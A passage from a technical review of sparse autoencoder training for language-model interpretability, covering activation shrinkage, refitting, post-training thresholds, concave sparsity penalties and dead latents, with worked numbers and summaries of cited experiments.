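To train the path that selects latents, Rajamanoharan and colleagues require its penalized outputs to reconstruct x as well. They use a frozen copy of the decoder for this, so that the second, shrunken reconstruction doesn't alter the real decoder. In another experiment, they removed that protection and performance dropped. They take this as support for keeping the penalty away from every parameter that doesn't need it.

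### Percentages from a toy model

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, the independent researcher Bal (2026) measured the effect of the same refit on a tiny synthetic model that compresses 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions. Each feature is absent from an input with probability 95% and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The model dropped the 10 least important features and represented the other 22 well.

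Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the 8-dimensional vectors and refitted two of them, at nearly the same L0, on 5,000 held-out vectors:

| | L1 SAE (c = 0.1) | TopK SAE (k = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 4.23 | 4.00 |
| Improvement in MSE from refitting | 91.2% | 64.8% |
| Average change in active magnitudes | +22.5% | −0.05% |
| Share of the 22 features with a matching decoder direction | 77% | 100% |

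Bal says refitting closed 91.2% of the L1 SAE's "reconstruction gap" but gives no formula for the gap. The figure is almost certainly the fall in the SAE's own error, because the results list the same number as an improvement in MSE and the TopK SAE has a gap as well. This differs from the gap between ReLU and TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues only partly closed.

The change in magnitudes clearly reproduces their finding. The L1 activations rose by almost a quarter, and the TopK activations didn't change on average. But the TopK SAE lost 65% of its error even though it had no shrinkage to correct, so 91% is not the share of the error due to shrinkage.

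Refitting is unusually powerful in the toy setting. An input contains on average only 1.1 of the 22 features, yet four latents are active, and their directions can span half of the 8-dimensional space. A refit can therefore reconstruct most vectors well even from poorly chosen latents. By contrast, the 128 active latents that Gao and colleagues use in several comparisons would span at most a sixth of the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model.

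The errors that Bal reports before refitting suggest the same thing. They averaged 0.0143 for the L1 SAE and 0.0106 for the TopK SAE over three training runs. If the percentages apply to these averages, refitting reduces the error to about 0.0013 for the L1 SAE and 0.0037 for TopK, so the L1 SAE ends up with the lower error. On language models, by contrast, refitted ReLU SAEs still did worse.

The same numbers allow a rough correction. Refitting removed about 0.0130 from the L1 SAE's error and 0.0069 from the TopK SAE's. If encoder problems unrelated to the penalty add the same amount of error to both SAEs, shrinkage accounts for the difference of about 0.0061, which is about 43% of the L1 SAE's error. That assumption is a guess, and the estimate applies only to this model.

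The toy model's true features are known, so it also shows what refitting doesn't fix. The last row of the table counts a feature as matched if some decoder direction has an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. Nearly a quarter of the features had no match in the L1 SAE. Refitting cut the SAE's error by 91%, but all of those features remained unmatched.

Even the TopK SAE's perfect score overstates its performance. For 2 of the 22 features, the matching latent never fired when the feature was present. In both cases, the toy model had placed two features in exactly opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one latent for the pair. Since a latent's activation can't be negative, it fired for only one of them. A refit can't recover the other feature because the latent isn't in the support, and even if it were, the sign constraint would rule out the negative value required.

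### Bounds on shrinkage

These percentages conflict less than they appear to, because the corrections differ in what they can change. With the support and decoder fixed, a multiplier per latent removes the least error, a multiplier plus a shift removes at least as much, and refitting the activations on every token removes as much as any correction can. The per-token refit therefore gives an upper bound on the error due to shrinkage, but a loose one, because it also corrects every other mistake in the magnitudes.

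Fixed corrections instead underestimate how much of the error comes from shrinkage, because they miss the part that varies from token to token with the overlap between active latents. Any improvement they make in a baseline SAE is probably an effect of the penalty. Without a penalty, a converged ReLU SAE would already have the best multiplier and shift for each latent, so fitting them again would gain nothing. Wright and Sharkey's 9% is therefore closer to a lower bound.

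The formula for an ideal encoder gives a third estimate. In the layer 5 SAE, each active latent should lose about 0.51, and about 50 latents are active per token. If the active directions are at right angles, the squared error from shrinkage is about 13, which would be about 40% of the total of 33 (the reported MSE times 512 entries).

This estimate depends heavily on the angles between active directions. If every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.05, the error from shrinkage drops to about 3.8, or 12% of the total. Fine-tuning reduced this layer's MSE by 10%. Shrinkage therefore plausibly explains between a tenth and two-fifths of this SAE's squared error, unless its active directions tend to oppose each other. Most of the error has some other cause, which is consistent with the small gain Rajamanoharan and colleagues got from removing shrinkage alone.

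### Choosing the latents again

Refitting keeps the latents the encoder selected. Inference-time optimization, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied to baseline and gated SAEs in 2024, uses only the decoder. For each token, it searches for the best reconstruction that uses at most k decoder directions with positive strengths. Gao and colleagues explicitly distinguish their test from this one, because choosing the directions again can correct errors in selection as well as in magnitude.

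Finding the exact optimum is intractable for SAEs with many thousands of latents, so the Google DeepMind team used a greedy algorithm called gradient pursuit. At each step, it compares the unreconstructed part of x with every decoder direction and selects the latent whose direction matches best. It then adjusts the strengths of all the latents selected so far and repeats until it reaches the limit.

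The results separate decoder quality from encoder quality. Inference-time optimization improved on the baseline SAE's encoder more than on the gated SAE's. Adding the learned rescale and shift to the baseline didn't fully remove this difference, so the baseline encoder also seems to be worse at selecting latents.

The decoders were closer in quality. Gated decoders had a small but real advantage at most levels of sparsity, but the best baseline decoder was nearly as good as the best gated one. This complicates the claim that gated SAEs perform better because they learn better directions. However, the best baseline decoder came from an SAE with an L0 of about 99, compared with about 20 for the best gated decoder.

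Inference-time optimization gives better reconstructions, but that doesn't make it a replacement for the encoder. Bricken and colleagues argued that a language model can't plausibly run an iterative search on its own activations, so a concept that only such a search can find may be one the model never uses. Rajamanoharan and colleagues leave that question open. They also raise a practical problem. Methods for tracing how a model computes its outputs often need an explicit encoder, and they consider iterative algorithms less suited to that work.

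More surprisingly, the decoder of a baseline SAE trained to an L0 of about 100 was better for reconstruction with 10 latents per token than the decoder of one trained to an L0 of about 10. The stronger L1 penalty used to reach the lower L0 may damage the directions, as in the example of the tilted pair. But baseline SAEs also tend to have many latents that fire very weakly. These inflate L0 while contributing little to the reconstruction, so an SAE with a nominal L0 of 100 may rely on far fewer latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues accept that pruning these weak activations after training, which takes very little computation, might close some of the gap between baseline and gated SAEs.

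## What is gained by raising the activation threshold after training?

Pruning weak activations after training requires only one parameter, a threshold θ. It sets every activation at or below θ to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The SAE's weights don't change, so anyone with a trained SAE can try several thresholds and pick one.

Suppose eight latents fire on a token, with these activations:

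4.8, 2.1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.08, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01

With θ = 0.1 they become:

4.8, 2.1, 0.9, 0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0

Raising the threshold halves the number of active latents, although the four activations it removes made up only 2% of the total. It does not correct any shrinkage in the other four. If the L1 penalty subtracted 0.2 from each, the strongest stays at 4.8 when it should be 5.0.

Statisticians call this operation hard thresholding. *High dimensional thresholded regression and shrinkage effect* (2016) explains that when the predictors are orthonormal, a penalty on the number of non-zero coefficients produces hard thresholding, whereas an L1 penalty produces soft thresholding, the constant subtraction that causes shrinkage. A baseline SAE with a threshold added after training applies soft thresholding and then hard thresholding.

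Raising the threshold and lowering the encoder's bias both set weak activations to zero, but lowering the bias also shrinks the activations that remain. Lowering the bias by 0.1 turns an activation of 0.2 into 0.1, while a threshold of 0.1 leaves it at 0.2. The two are easy to confuse, and Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), whose post *Improving SAE's by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features* contains the main experiment on thresholding, corrected their text after a commenter pointed out the difference.

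### Weak firings often don't fit the label

Researchers usually name a latent after the examples that activate it most strongly, but the name often doesn't fit the examples that activate it weakly. One of Riggs and Brinkmann's latents fires mostly on apostrophes. Some of its weaker activations are on related tokens, but a great many are on unrelated ones. They saw a similar pattern among the latents that fire on a single token. If 20 latents fire, roughly the top five make sense, and the other 15 make less and less sense as their activations get weaker.

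*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises this problem for a much larger SAE, in which Anthropic had found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. The critique's estimate, made by eye from a graph, is that the label fits less than 10% of the latent's activations, and that those are all very strong. This percentage overstates the problem because it gives an activation of 0.01 the same weight as an activation of 10.

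Gao and colleagues describe a more extreme case, a latent that turned up repeatedly in their SAEs for GPT-2 small. It marks the first token of a text, where its activation is typically between 14.6 and 14.8. But it fires on about 30% of all tokens, mostly at much lower values and with no pattern they could interpret. They conjecture that these weaker firings are interference from the first-token direction. A threshold of 10, for example, would remove the weaker firings from this latent, but it would also silence most other latents.

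### Four ways to remove weak activations

Riggs and Brinkmann worked on the residual stream at layer 3 of Pythia-70M-deduped, a version of Pythia-70M trained on text with the duplicates removed. Their SAE had four times as many latents as the activation vector has entries, and they trained it on 400 million tokens. They then compared four rules for deleting weak activations:

| Applied to | Rule |
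|---|---|
| Each token | Delete the k weakest activations |
| Each latent | Delete activations below a percentage of the latent's maximum, such as 10% |
| Each latent | Delete a fixed share of its activations, such as the weakest tenth |
| Everything at once | Delete every activation below one threshold, such as 0.1 |

The single global threshold gave the best trade-off between L0 and downstream loss. There was reason to expect the rules for individual latents to do well too, because some latents fire about ten times as strongly as others on average.

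A short calculation makes this less surprising, at least for squared error. Write r for the part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Deleting an activation a with decoder direction d changes the squared error by

a² + 2a(d · r)

In the one-latent case, the reconstruction falls short by c/2 along d, so deleting an activation a increases the squared error by a² + c·a. This increase depends on the activation's size, not on which latent produced it. A global threshold therefore lowers L0 with the least added error, because it deletes the smallest activations wherever they occur. A rule that deletes activations below 10% of each latent's maximum would delete an activation of 2.9 from a latent that peaks at 30, but keep an activation of 0.05 from a latent that peaks at 0.4. With c = 0.4, deleting the first adds over 400 times as much error as deleting the second would.

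The calculation does not cover downstream loss, where some directions matter more than others. The experimental ranking is fairly weak evidence because it comes from a single SAE, which is not the one used in the post's other plots.

Halving L0 with the global threshold raised the downstream loss by about 0.08, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.08. This is small compared with the increase from using an SAE of this kind at all. Wright and Sharkey's third-layer SAE, also four times as wide as its input, raised Pythia-70M's loss by roughly 0.75. However, the losses in Riggs and Brinkmann's post are unusually high, which they attribute mainly to evaluation text that starts mid-document, so the 0.08 may not carry over to ordinary text.

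They repeated the experiment on SAEs trained with different L1 coefficients and saw the same pattern.

### Noise or signal?

Whether raising the threshold removes anything useful depends on what the weak activations represent. Some may be false positives, in which the encoder responds to one concept as if it were another with a similar direction. Deleting these should improve the reconstruction, because the SAE was adding something that wasn't there. Others may accurately reproduce random variation in the language model's activations. Deleting those would raise MSE but not change the downstream loss, since the model doesn't use the variation. If the weak activations carry information that the model uses, deleting them should raise both MSE and downstream loss.

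Riggs and Brinkmann ran the test with the second possibility in mind, and would have counted a higher MSE with an unchanged downstream loss as support for it, but both got worse. This counts against weak activations being only noise, although the deleted half could still contain a lot of noise along with some signal.

Weak activations can be useful without matching their latents' labels. A latent can lower the error because its direction happens to correct small errors left by other latents. Such an activation would help the model's predictions but be impossible to interpret. The apostrophe latent's stray activations may therefore be useful yet unrelated to apostrophes.

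Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) reports a similarly uncertain result. The team took an SAE with an L0 of about 40 and computed one interpretable latent's activations with both the SAE's own encoder and gradient pursuit, the greedy search that uses only the decoder. The two methods agreed closely where the latent was strongly active, but their values were barely correlated where it was weakly active. The team couldn't tell whether this meant that weak activations are mostly noise or that the two methods detect real but weak features differently. Some disagreement at the low end was inevitable because gradient pursuit rarely assigns small values.

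Most of these judgments rest on a person looking at a few latents. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses a more systematic method, which divides a latent's activations into ten bands by strength. A language model sees four examples from one band and one example on which the latent is silent, and has to pick the odd one out. Its accuracy in each band indicates whether examples at that strength still have something in common, so a researcher could set θ at the strength below which they no longer do.

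### Training with a low penalty and thresholding afterwards

Raising the threshold of an existing SAE only makes it sparser. This becomes relevant to shrinkage when researchers plan to raise the threshold and therefore train the SAE with a lower L1 coefficient.

With a threshold added, the baseline SAE's output in the one-latent case becomes

g − c/2 if g > c/2 + θ, and 0 otherwise

The cutoff is now θ + c/2, but only c/2 is subtracted from the activations that survive. Lowering c and raising θ by half as much therefore reduces the shrinkage without changing the cutoff.

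Take the earlier example in which overlap between directions produces spurious strengths of up to 0.5. Removing them with the penalty alone requires c = 1. The alternative is c = 0.1 with a threshold of 0.45, which has the same cutoff of 0.5:

| True strength g | c = 1, no threshold | c = 0.1, no threshold | c = 0.1, θ = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (spurious) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
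| 2 | 1.5 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 4.95 |

The first and last columns have the same support, but each genuine activation loses 0.5 in one and 0.05 in the other, so the squared error from shrinkage differs by a factor of 100. Raising the threshold allows a weaker penalty, which causes less shrinkage, but it doesn't restore any of the activation that is lost.

In Wright and Sharkey's SAE, an L1 coefficient of 0.002 subtracts about 0.51 from each activation. Lowering the coefficient to 0.0005 would reduce this to 0.13, and a threshold of 0.38 added after training would bring the cutoff back to 0.51.

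Gao and colleagues replaced the activation function of trained ReLU SAEs at test time with either a fixed threshold or TopK. Both gave almost the same curve of MSE against L0. Training with a low L1 coefficient and then making the activations sparser at test time was sometimes better than training with a higher coefficient that gave a similar L0 directly.

Gao and colleagues credit Google DeepMind with finding the same thing independently, and the DeepMind update reports a closely matching result. Its main evidence is the decoder comparison described earlier, which replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit and so couldn't show that simple pruning works. The DeepMind team therefore also tried keeping the original encoder and setting all but its k largest activations to zero, which supported a similar conclusion. They suggest that researchers should perhaps train SAEs at a higher L0 than seems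 best for interpretability and reduce it afterwards. They measured downstream loss, while Gao and colleagues measured MSE, so the agreement doesn't depend on one metric.

Less shrinkage is probably only part of the explanation. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that training at too low an L0 also makes latents learn the wrong directions, even in SAEs with no L1 penalty. They generated artificial data from 50 known features, with 11 active on average. They then trained BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active latents. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the true features. At an L0 of 5, every latent combined its own feature with parts of others that tended to occur with it, because mixed directions reconstruct the data better when few latents can fire.

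The direction in which L0 changed during training also mattered. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 still learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 and rose to 11 never fully recovered. This favors starting dense. However, training in that experiment continued while L0 fell and for a while afterwards, so the weights could adapt, which they can't do when a threshold is applied after training.

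Gao and colleagues' "sometimes" matters, but plots of error against L0 may also be unfair to pruned SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso took an SAE with the correct directions and limited it to an L0 of 5 without changing its weights. Its MSE was 4.88. The SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had an MSE of only 2.73, even though its directions were wrong. A pruned SAE can therefore have a higher error at the same L0 because its latents are cleaner. This is hard to detect in a real language model, where nobody knows the true features.

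### What the threshold leaves undone

The penalty can't be lowered to zero, because the SAE needs some pressure toward sparsity while it learns its directions. Some shrinkage therefore remains in every activation above the threshold.

The decoder directions and both sets of biases were also trained to reconstruct the input with the weak activations included, and nothing compensates for these activations once the higher threshold removes them. Because activations are never negative, the deleted contributions don't average out to zero. The reconstruction therefore shifts by a constant amount, which the decoder bias could have absorbed if it had been trained with the threshold in place.

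A global threshold θ also silences any latent whose activation never exceeds θ, however well that latent tracks its concept. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, measured a similar loss in SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. They trained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with 128 active latents per token, reduced the number to 64 and 32 at test time, and counted the latents that fired less than once in 100,000 tokens. These almost dead latents became more common as the limit fell. An SAE trained to reconstruct well at every limit up to 128 kept significantly more of its latents in use.

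The global threshold gave the best downstream loss at a given L0, though that measure hardly changes when the threshold silences a weak but meaningful latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso see no reason why all latents should share a threshold, and suspect that a single one can be too high for some latents and too low for others in the same SAE. Later designs learn a separate threshold for each latent during training.

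Refitting after thresholding is a remedy that takes less compute. *Thresholded Lasso for high dimensional variable selection and statistical estimation* (2010) describes the statistical version, which thresholds the lasso's coefficients and then refits those that remain. For an SAE, the closest equivalent is Wright and Sharkey's fine-tuning. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) fine-tunes SAEs this way after pruning them, partly to undo shrinkage and partly because it may repair flaws introduced by the pruning.

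Removing weak activations before rescaling can also make the rescaling work better. In the earlier example of a latent that outputs 0.5 or 4.5 when the true strengths are 1 and 5, the best single multiplier removed only 61% of the shrinkage error. With a threshold of 1, only the 4.5 remains, and a multiplier of about 1.11 restores it to 5. However, the latent no longer detects the concept when its true strength is 1.

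## What do concave penalties change, and did the square root help?

A concave penalty changes the training loss, unlike a threshold added after training. It pushes weak activations toward zero harder than strong ones. The simplest version replaces each activation in the L1 sum with its square root. In Riggs and Brinkmann's tests, this gave a better trade-off than L1 at all but the lowest L0 and removed much of the shrinkage. However, it also left more latents that rarely fired, and dead latents were a problem with at least one other concave penalty.

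### The slope determines the shrinkage

Write P(a) for the penalty on an activation a. In the one-latent case, training minimizes (a − g)² + P(a), where g is the concept's true strength. At any minimum above zero the slopes of the two terms cancel, which gives

a = g − P′(a)/2

where P′(a) is the slope of the penalty at a. The activation loses half of that slope, however large the penalty itself is. L1 has the same slope everywhere, so it takes the same amount from every activation. The slope of a concave penalty falls as the activation grows:

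| Penalty | P(a) | Slope | Slope at 0.01 | Slope at 1 | Slope at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | c·a | c | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Square root | c·√a | c/(2√a) | 2 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| Tanh | (A/B)·tanh(Ba) | A·sech²(Ba) | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Tanh rises almost in a straight line near zero and then levels off at 1, and sech² is its slope. A sets how steeply the penalty starts, and B sets how soon it levels off. The numbers use c = A = 0.4 and B = 2. Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues (2024) tried this penalty at Anthropic in *Tanh Penalty in Dictionary Learning*.

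With the same values, the best outputs are:

| True strength g | L1 | Square root | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.985 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 4.96 | 5.0 |

L1 shrinks both the concept with strength 1 and the strongest concept by 0.2. The square root shrinks the first by about 0.11 and the second by less than 0.05, while tanh barely shrinks either.

The table understates the advantage of the square root, because the penalties have different cutoffs. L1 and tanh set concepts of strength up to 0.2 to zero, while the square root does so up to 0.51. L1 would need a c of about 1.03 to reach the same cutoff, and every surviving activation would then shrink by 0.51. A concept of strength 1 would come out at 0.49, compared with 0.89 under the square root.

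### The jump

The square root also introduces a jump at the cutoff. Under L1, the best output rises smoothly from zero as the true strength passes 0.2. Under the square root, it stays at zero until the true strength reaches 0.51, then jumps to 0.34. The best output is never between 0 and 0.34, because an activation that small would incur a high penalty for little gain in accuracy.

For a penalty of c·aᵖ, with p between 0 and 1, the output jumps to

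(c(1 − p))^(1/(2 − p))

A lower exponent p gives a bigger jump and less shrinkage above it. With c = 0.4 and a fourth-root penalty, the best output jumps from 0 to 0.50 when the true strength reaches 0.59. As p approaches zero, the penalty becomes a count of active latents, and the best output is given by hard thresholding, which jumps from 0 to 0.63 and causes no shrinkage.

A ReLU encoder can't produce a jump. For a single concept, its output is a straight line cut off at zero. A line that passes through the best outputs for strengths 1 and 5 also gives 0.18 at strength 0.3, where the best output is zero. A line that is zero at 0.3 and correct at 1 gives 6.0 at strength 5, which is too high. A ReLU SAE therefore has to compromise and gets only part of the benefit shown in the table. ProLU can produce a jump, and researchers later combined it with the square root penalty.

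With the tanh penalty at these settings, the output rises continuously from zero, without a jump, because the penalty's slope falls too slowly to outweigh the curvature of the squared error.

### Local minima, dead latents and scale

Unlike L1, concave penalties are not convex. Suppose two latents have the same decoder direction, and a concept in that direction has strength 1. The L1 penalty is the same whether one latent takes the whole activation or the two share it equally. The square root penalty is 1.41 times as large when they share it, so it favors using one latent, as an interpretable SAE should. But either latent could take the activation, and gradient descent settles on whichever started with the larger share. With thousands of overlapping latents, many such choices interact, and training can get stuck in a poor combination.

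The square root creates a second trap, even with one latent. The slope of √a is infinite at zero, so zero is always a local minimum, however strong the concept is. With c = 0.4 and a true strength of 1, the best output is 0.89, but gradient descent pushes any activation below about 0.01 down to zero, whereas with L1 it would push the same activation up.

This matters most early in training, when a latent's direction is still poor and its activations are small. At an activation of 0.0001, the square root penalty has a slope of 20, which is 50 times the slope under L1. Each latent has one encoder bias shared across all tokens, so the penalty on a few tiny activations can lower the latent's output on every token. Once the latent outputs zero on every input, it is dead, because the ReLU passes no gradient.

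The scale of the data is a more practical problem. If the activation vectors double in size, an L1 SAE needs c doubled to behave as before, and a square-root SAE needs c multiplied by 2.83. Tanh needs changes to both A and B, so a value of B that suits one layer of a language model may be wrong for another layer with larger activations.

Statisticians had used concave penalties for years to avoid the lasso's bias. Fan and Li introduced SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation) in 2001. Its slope matches L1's near zero but falls to zero for large coefficients, so they are not shrunk. Zhang's MCP (minimax concave penalty, 2010) is similar, but its slope starts to fall as soon as a coefficient moves away from zero. The reweighted L1 method of Candès, Wakin and Boyd (2008) solves a series of L1 problems and, after each one, lowers the penalty on the coefficients that came out large.

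### The square-root runs

Riggs and Brinkmann tried the square-root penalty to reduce the weak, uninterpretable activations that they had been deleting with a threshold. Lucia Quirke had trained SAEs with this penalty and had the impression that they produced fewer such activations. Riggs and Brinkmann's comparison used the same model, layer and SAE width as the thresholding experiment, with no method for reviving dead latents.

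At the same L0, the square root gave a lower downstream loss than L1 when L0 was above about 15, and a higher loss below that. Riggs and Brinkmann don't explain the reversal. One possibility is that a low L0 requires a large c, which makes the ideal jump larger and harder for a ReLU to approximate, and also makes latents more likely to die.

They then split the reconstruction error into length and direction. The ratio of the reconstruction's length to the original's changed most, moving much closer to 1. This is expected from the slope analysis, since long reconstructions depend on strong activations. The cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the original also improved. Rescaling a whole reconstruction doesn't change its cosine similarity, so the gain wasn't just a uniform correction of length.

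The median activation rose from 0.28 with the L1 penalty to 0.43 with the square root penalty. Less shrinkage would raise the median, but so would removing weak activations and leaving the rest unchanged, and probably both happened.

The square root also produced more latents with a firing frequency below 1 in 100,000. Riggs and Brinkmann measured these frequencies on only 100,000 tokens, so a latent in this group never fired in the sample. Some of these latents may detect rare concepts, and others may be dead.

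A fourth-root penalty did worse than the square root. It has an even smaller slope at high activations, so it should shrink them less, but its steeper slope near zero evidently outweighed that benefit.

Riggs and Brinkmann suggested tuning the balance between weak and strong activations by replacing √a with √(0.1a). This wouldn't work, because √(0.1a) is about 0.32√a, which has the same effect as lowering the penalty coefficient c. Changing the balance requires a different exponent or a function with its own scale, such as tanh.

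All of this comes from one layer of one small model, and the post doesn't compare how interpretable the two sets of latents are.

### An approximation to L0

Farrell went closer to a direct count of the active latents. *Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders* replaces L1 with the sum of

a/(a + ε)

over all latents. Each term is zero for a silent latent and approaches 1 for a strong one. With ε = 0.2, the value in Farrell's main runs, an activation of 4.8 counts as 0.96 and an activation of 0.05 counts as 0.2. The slope is ε/(a + ε)², which is 5 at zero, 0.14 at an activation of 1 and 0.007 at 5. A smaller ε gives a better approximation of L0 but leaves very little slope at high activations. A test with ε = 0.05 lowered the MSE very slightly and needed more training tokens.

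Farrell also added a term to prevent dead latents. It penalizes each latent that fires on less than 1 token in 100,000, and the penalty is the number of powers of ten by which the latent's frequency falls below that threshold. The penalty is 1 for a latent that fires once in a million tokens and 2 for one that fires once in ten million. A batch of 4,096 tokens is too small to measure frequencies this low, so the training code averages the frequency over many past batches and takes the gradient from the current one.

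The test used the residual stream at layer 1 of GPT-2 small. For comparison, Farrell took an existing L1 SAE by Joseph Bloom and copied its width, learning rate, batch size and number of training steps. The new SAEs differ in the weight on the L0 term:

| SAE | L0 | MSE | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 reference | 14.60 | 0.00110 | 3,777 |
| Weight 0.00003 | 19.34 | 0.00070 | 79 |
| Weight 0.000035 | 16.94 | 0.00074 | 86 |
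| Weight 0.00005 | 13.76 | 0.00078 | 94 |
| Weight 0.00007 | 10.95 | 0.00087 | 161 |
| Weight 0.00009 | 9.27 | 0.00093 | 218 |

The last three have a lower L0 and a lower MSE than the reference. The one with a weight of 0.00005 has a 6% lower L0 and about 30% lower MSE. Farrell found similar improvements at layers 2 and 9.

The reference also had thousands of dead latents, so part of the gain could come from the frequency term. Farrell informally compared the penalties in the discussion under the post. With the L0 term alone, half or more of the latents died and the MSE was a few times higher, much as with L1 alone. With L1 plus the frequency term, the MSE was similar to that of the new SAEs, but L0 was about twice as high. The concave penalty therefore seems to have roughly halved L0, but only when the frequency term kept the latents alive.

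As a side effect at the other end of the frequency range, the SAE with a weight of 0.00007 had seven latents that fired on more than 20% of tokens, while the L1 reference had none. Several of the seven appeared to track position, such as one that fired most strongly on the last token of each 128-token context. Because the concave penalty levels off, a latent can fire strongly on a large share of tokens with little extra penalty. The L1 penalty is ten times as large for an activation of 5 as for one of 0.5, but a/(a + 0.2) is only about 1.3 times as large.

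Farrell also tried tanh, which worked reasonably well and did not produce these dense latents, but had a worse combination of L0 and MSE. He inspected some random latents from the main runs and could interpret them, but did not compare them systematically with L1 latents.

### Other penalties, and a test on Othello

A report on the forum LessWrong compared several ways of inducing sparsity in SAEs for OthelloGPT, a small language model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The game provides 180 known concepts to look for, because each of 60 squares can be empty, hold the player's own piece or hold an opponent's piece. The report scored each SAE by how many of these concepts at least one latent detects with an AUROC above 0.9. AUROC is the probability that a latent's activation is higher on a random example with the concept than on a random example without it.

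An L1 SAE scored 29, an SAE with no sparsity penalty scored 1, and the best SAE trained with a smoothed version of L0 scored 38. The smoothed L0 result isn't good evidence for concave penalties, because the smoothed L0 isn't concave at low activations. It is an S-shaped curve, and in the best run it rose from nearly 0 to nearly 1 between activations of 0 and 10. Its slope was about 0.01 at zero and 0.23 at an activation of 5, so it pushed moderately strong activations down much harder than weak ones. That SAE also wasn't very sparse, with 33% of its activations above 1 on average.

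Another penalty in the report divides the square of the sum of the activations by the sum of their squares. If k latents fire equally strongly, the result is k. Doubling every activation doesn't change the penalty, so it can't cause uniform shrinkage. The best SAE trained with it scored only 21. The test uses AUROC, which depends on the order of a latent's activations and not their size. It therefore measures whether latents detect the right concepts, and removing uniform shrinkage didn't help with that.

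The highest score, 45, came from a leaky form of TopK, which uses no penalty and shrinks the smaller activations to a low level instead of setting them to zero. The report's author tuned each method with educated guesses and small batches of runs, and presents the results as a search for ideas worth testing further.

Google DeepMind also tried an alternative penalty. In an online discussion of gated SAEs, Rajamanoharan reported that it reduced shrinkage in ungated SAEs and gave "a decent boost to loss recovered at low L0", though the team didn't evaluate interpretability. He was replying to a question about a particular penalty and gave no formula, so his comment isn't evidence for the square root over tanh or any other form. The team then found that gated SAEs looked even better, and didn't try combining them with the penalty.

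### Lowering the exponent during training

If a steep slope near zero is dangerous mainly at the start of training, the penalty could begin as L1 and become concave later. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) call this p-annealing in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*. Wright had earlier tested the fine-tuning repair with Sharkey, and the team also included Brinkmann, who worked on the square-root post.

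The penalty is the sum of aᵖ over the active latents. The exponent p stays at 1 for a fixed number of steps, so the SAE first trains with ordinary L1, and then falls linearly to 0.2 by the end of training. In early experiments, training with a low p from the start got stuck in local optima. By the time p falls, useful latents have grown past the range in which a concave penalty would push them to zero.

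The coefficient has to change along with p. An activation of 0.1 contributes 0.1 to the penalty when p is 1, but 0.63 when p is 0.2, so a constant coefficient that suits the end of training is far too weak at the beginning. The team found that changing p with a constant coefficient was worse than using a fixed p throughout. To keep the total penalty about the same when p changes, they multiply the coefficient at each step by the ratio of the penalty at the old p to the penalty at the new p, calculated from recent batches.

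Lowering p still reduces the pressure on the activations. For a penalty of λaᵖ, the slope times the activation equals p times the penalty. If the total penalty stays the same while p drops from 1 to 0.2, the average slope, weighted by activation, drops to a fifth. Shrinkage is half the slope in the one-latent case, so it should fall by a similar factor.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs on each of two language models, one for chess and one for Othello. Each SAE had 4,096 or 8,192 latents and reconstructed the 512-dimensional residual stream after the sixth layer. They scored the SAEs with two new measures based on known facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3".

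The first, coverage, measures how well single latents match these facts. It is the highest F1 score any latent achieves on each fact, averaged over all the facts. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found. The second, board reconstruction, measures how well the whole board can be recovered from all the latents that are right at least 95% of the time about some fact.

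SAEs with p-annealing consistently beat those with a constant L1 penalty, both in coverage and on the usual plot of loss recovered against L0. They also had significantly less shrinkage. Their coverage was comparable to that of gated SAEs, which need more compute. But gated SAEs recovered more of the downstream loss in chess.

The gain in coverage must come mostly from better encoder or decoder directions rather than from reduced shrinkage. To compute coverage, Karvonen and colleagues turn each activation into "on" or "off" by comparing it with a fraction of the latent's maximum, and they try ten different fractions. Rescaling a latent therefore doesn't affect the result, and subtracting a constant from its activations has little effect. Similarly, in the experiment with frozen baseline SAEs, correcting the magnitudes alone recovered little of the gated SAE's advantage.

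The best SAEs of any type still fell far short of linear probes, which are classifiers trained directly on labeled examples. The SAEs' highest coverage of the pieces on the board was 0.48 in chess and 0.52 in Othello, while the probes reached 0.98 and 0.99.

P-annealing changes only the penalty, so it works with other SAE designs. Karvonen and colleagues also applied it to the gate of a gated SAE.

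### Does L1 itself kill latents?

Farrell's runs without the frequency term lost large numbers of latents under either penalty, so concavity can't be the only cause. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) argue that the geometry of L1 causes dead latents, which they call "feature starvation".

Their argument starts by treating an SAE encoder as a fast approximation to the lasso. When decoder directions are very similar, a tiny change in the input can sharply change the lasso's solution. Suppose two latents' decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.99, with c = 0.4. If the input lies exactly along the first direction, the best activations are 0.8 and 0. If it lies along the second, they are 0 and 0.8. The two inputs are 0.14 apart, but the activations move by 1.13, eight times as far. At a cosine similarity of 0.999,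 the activations move 25 times as far as the input.

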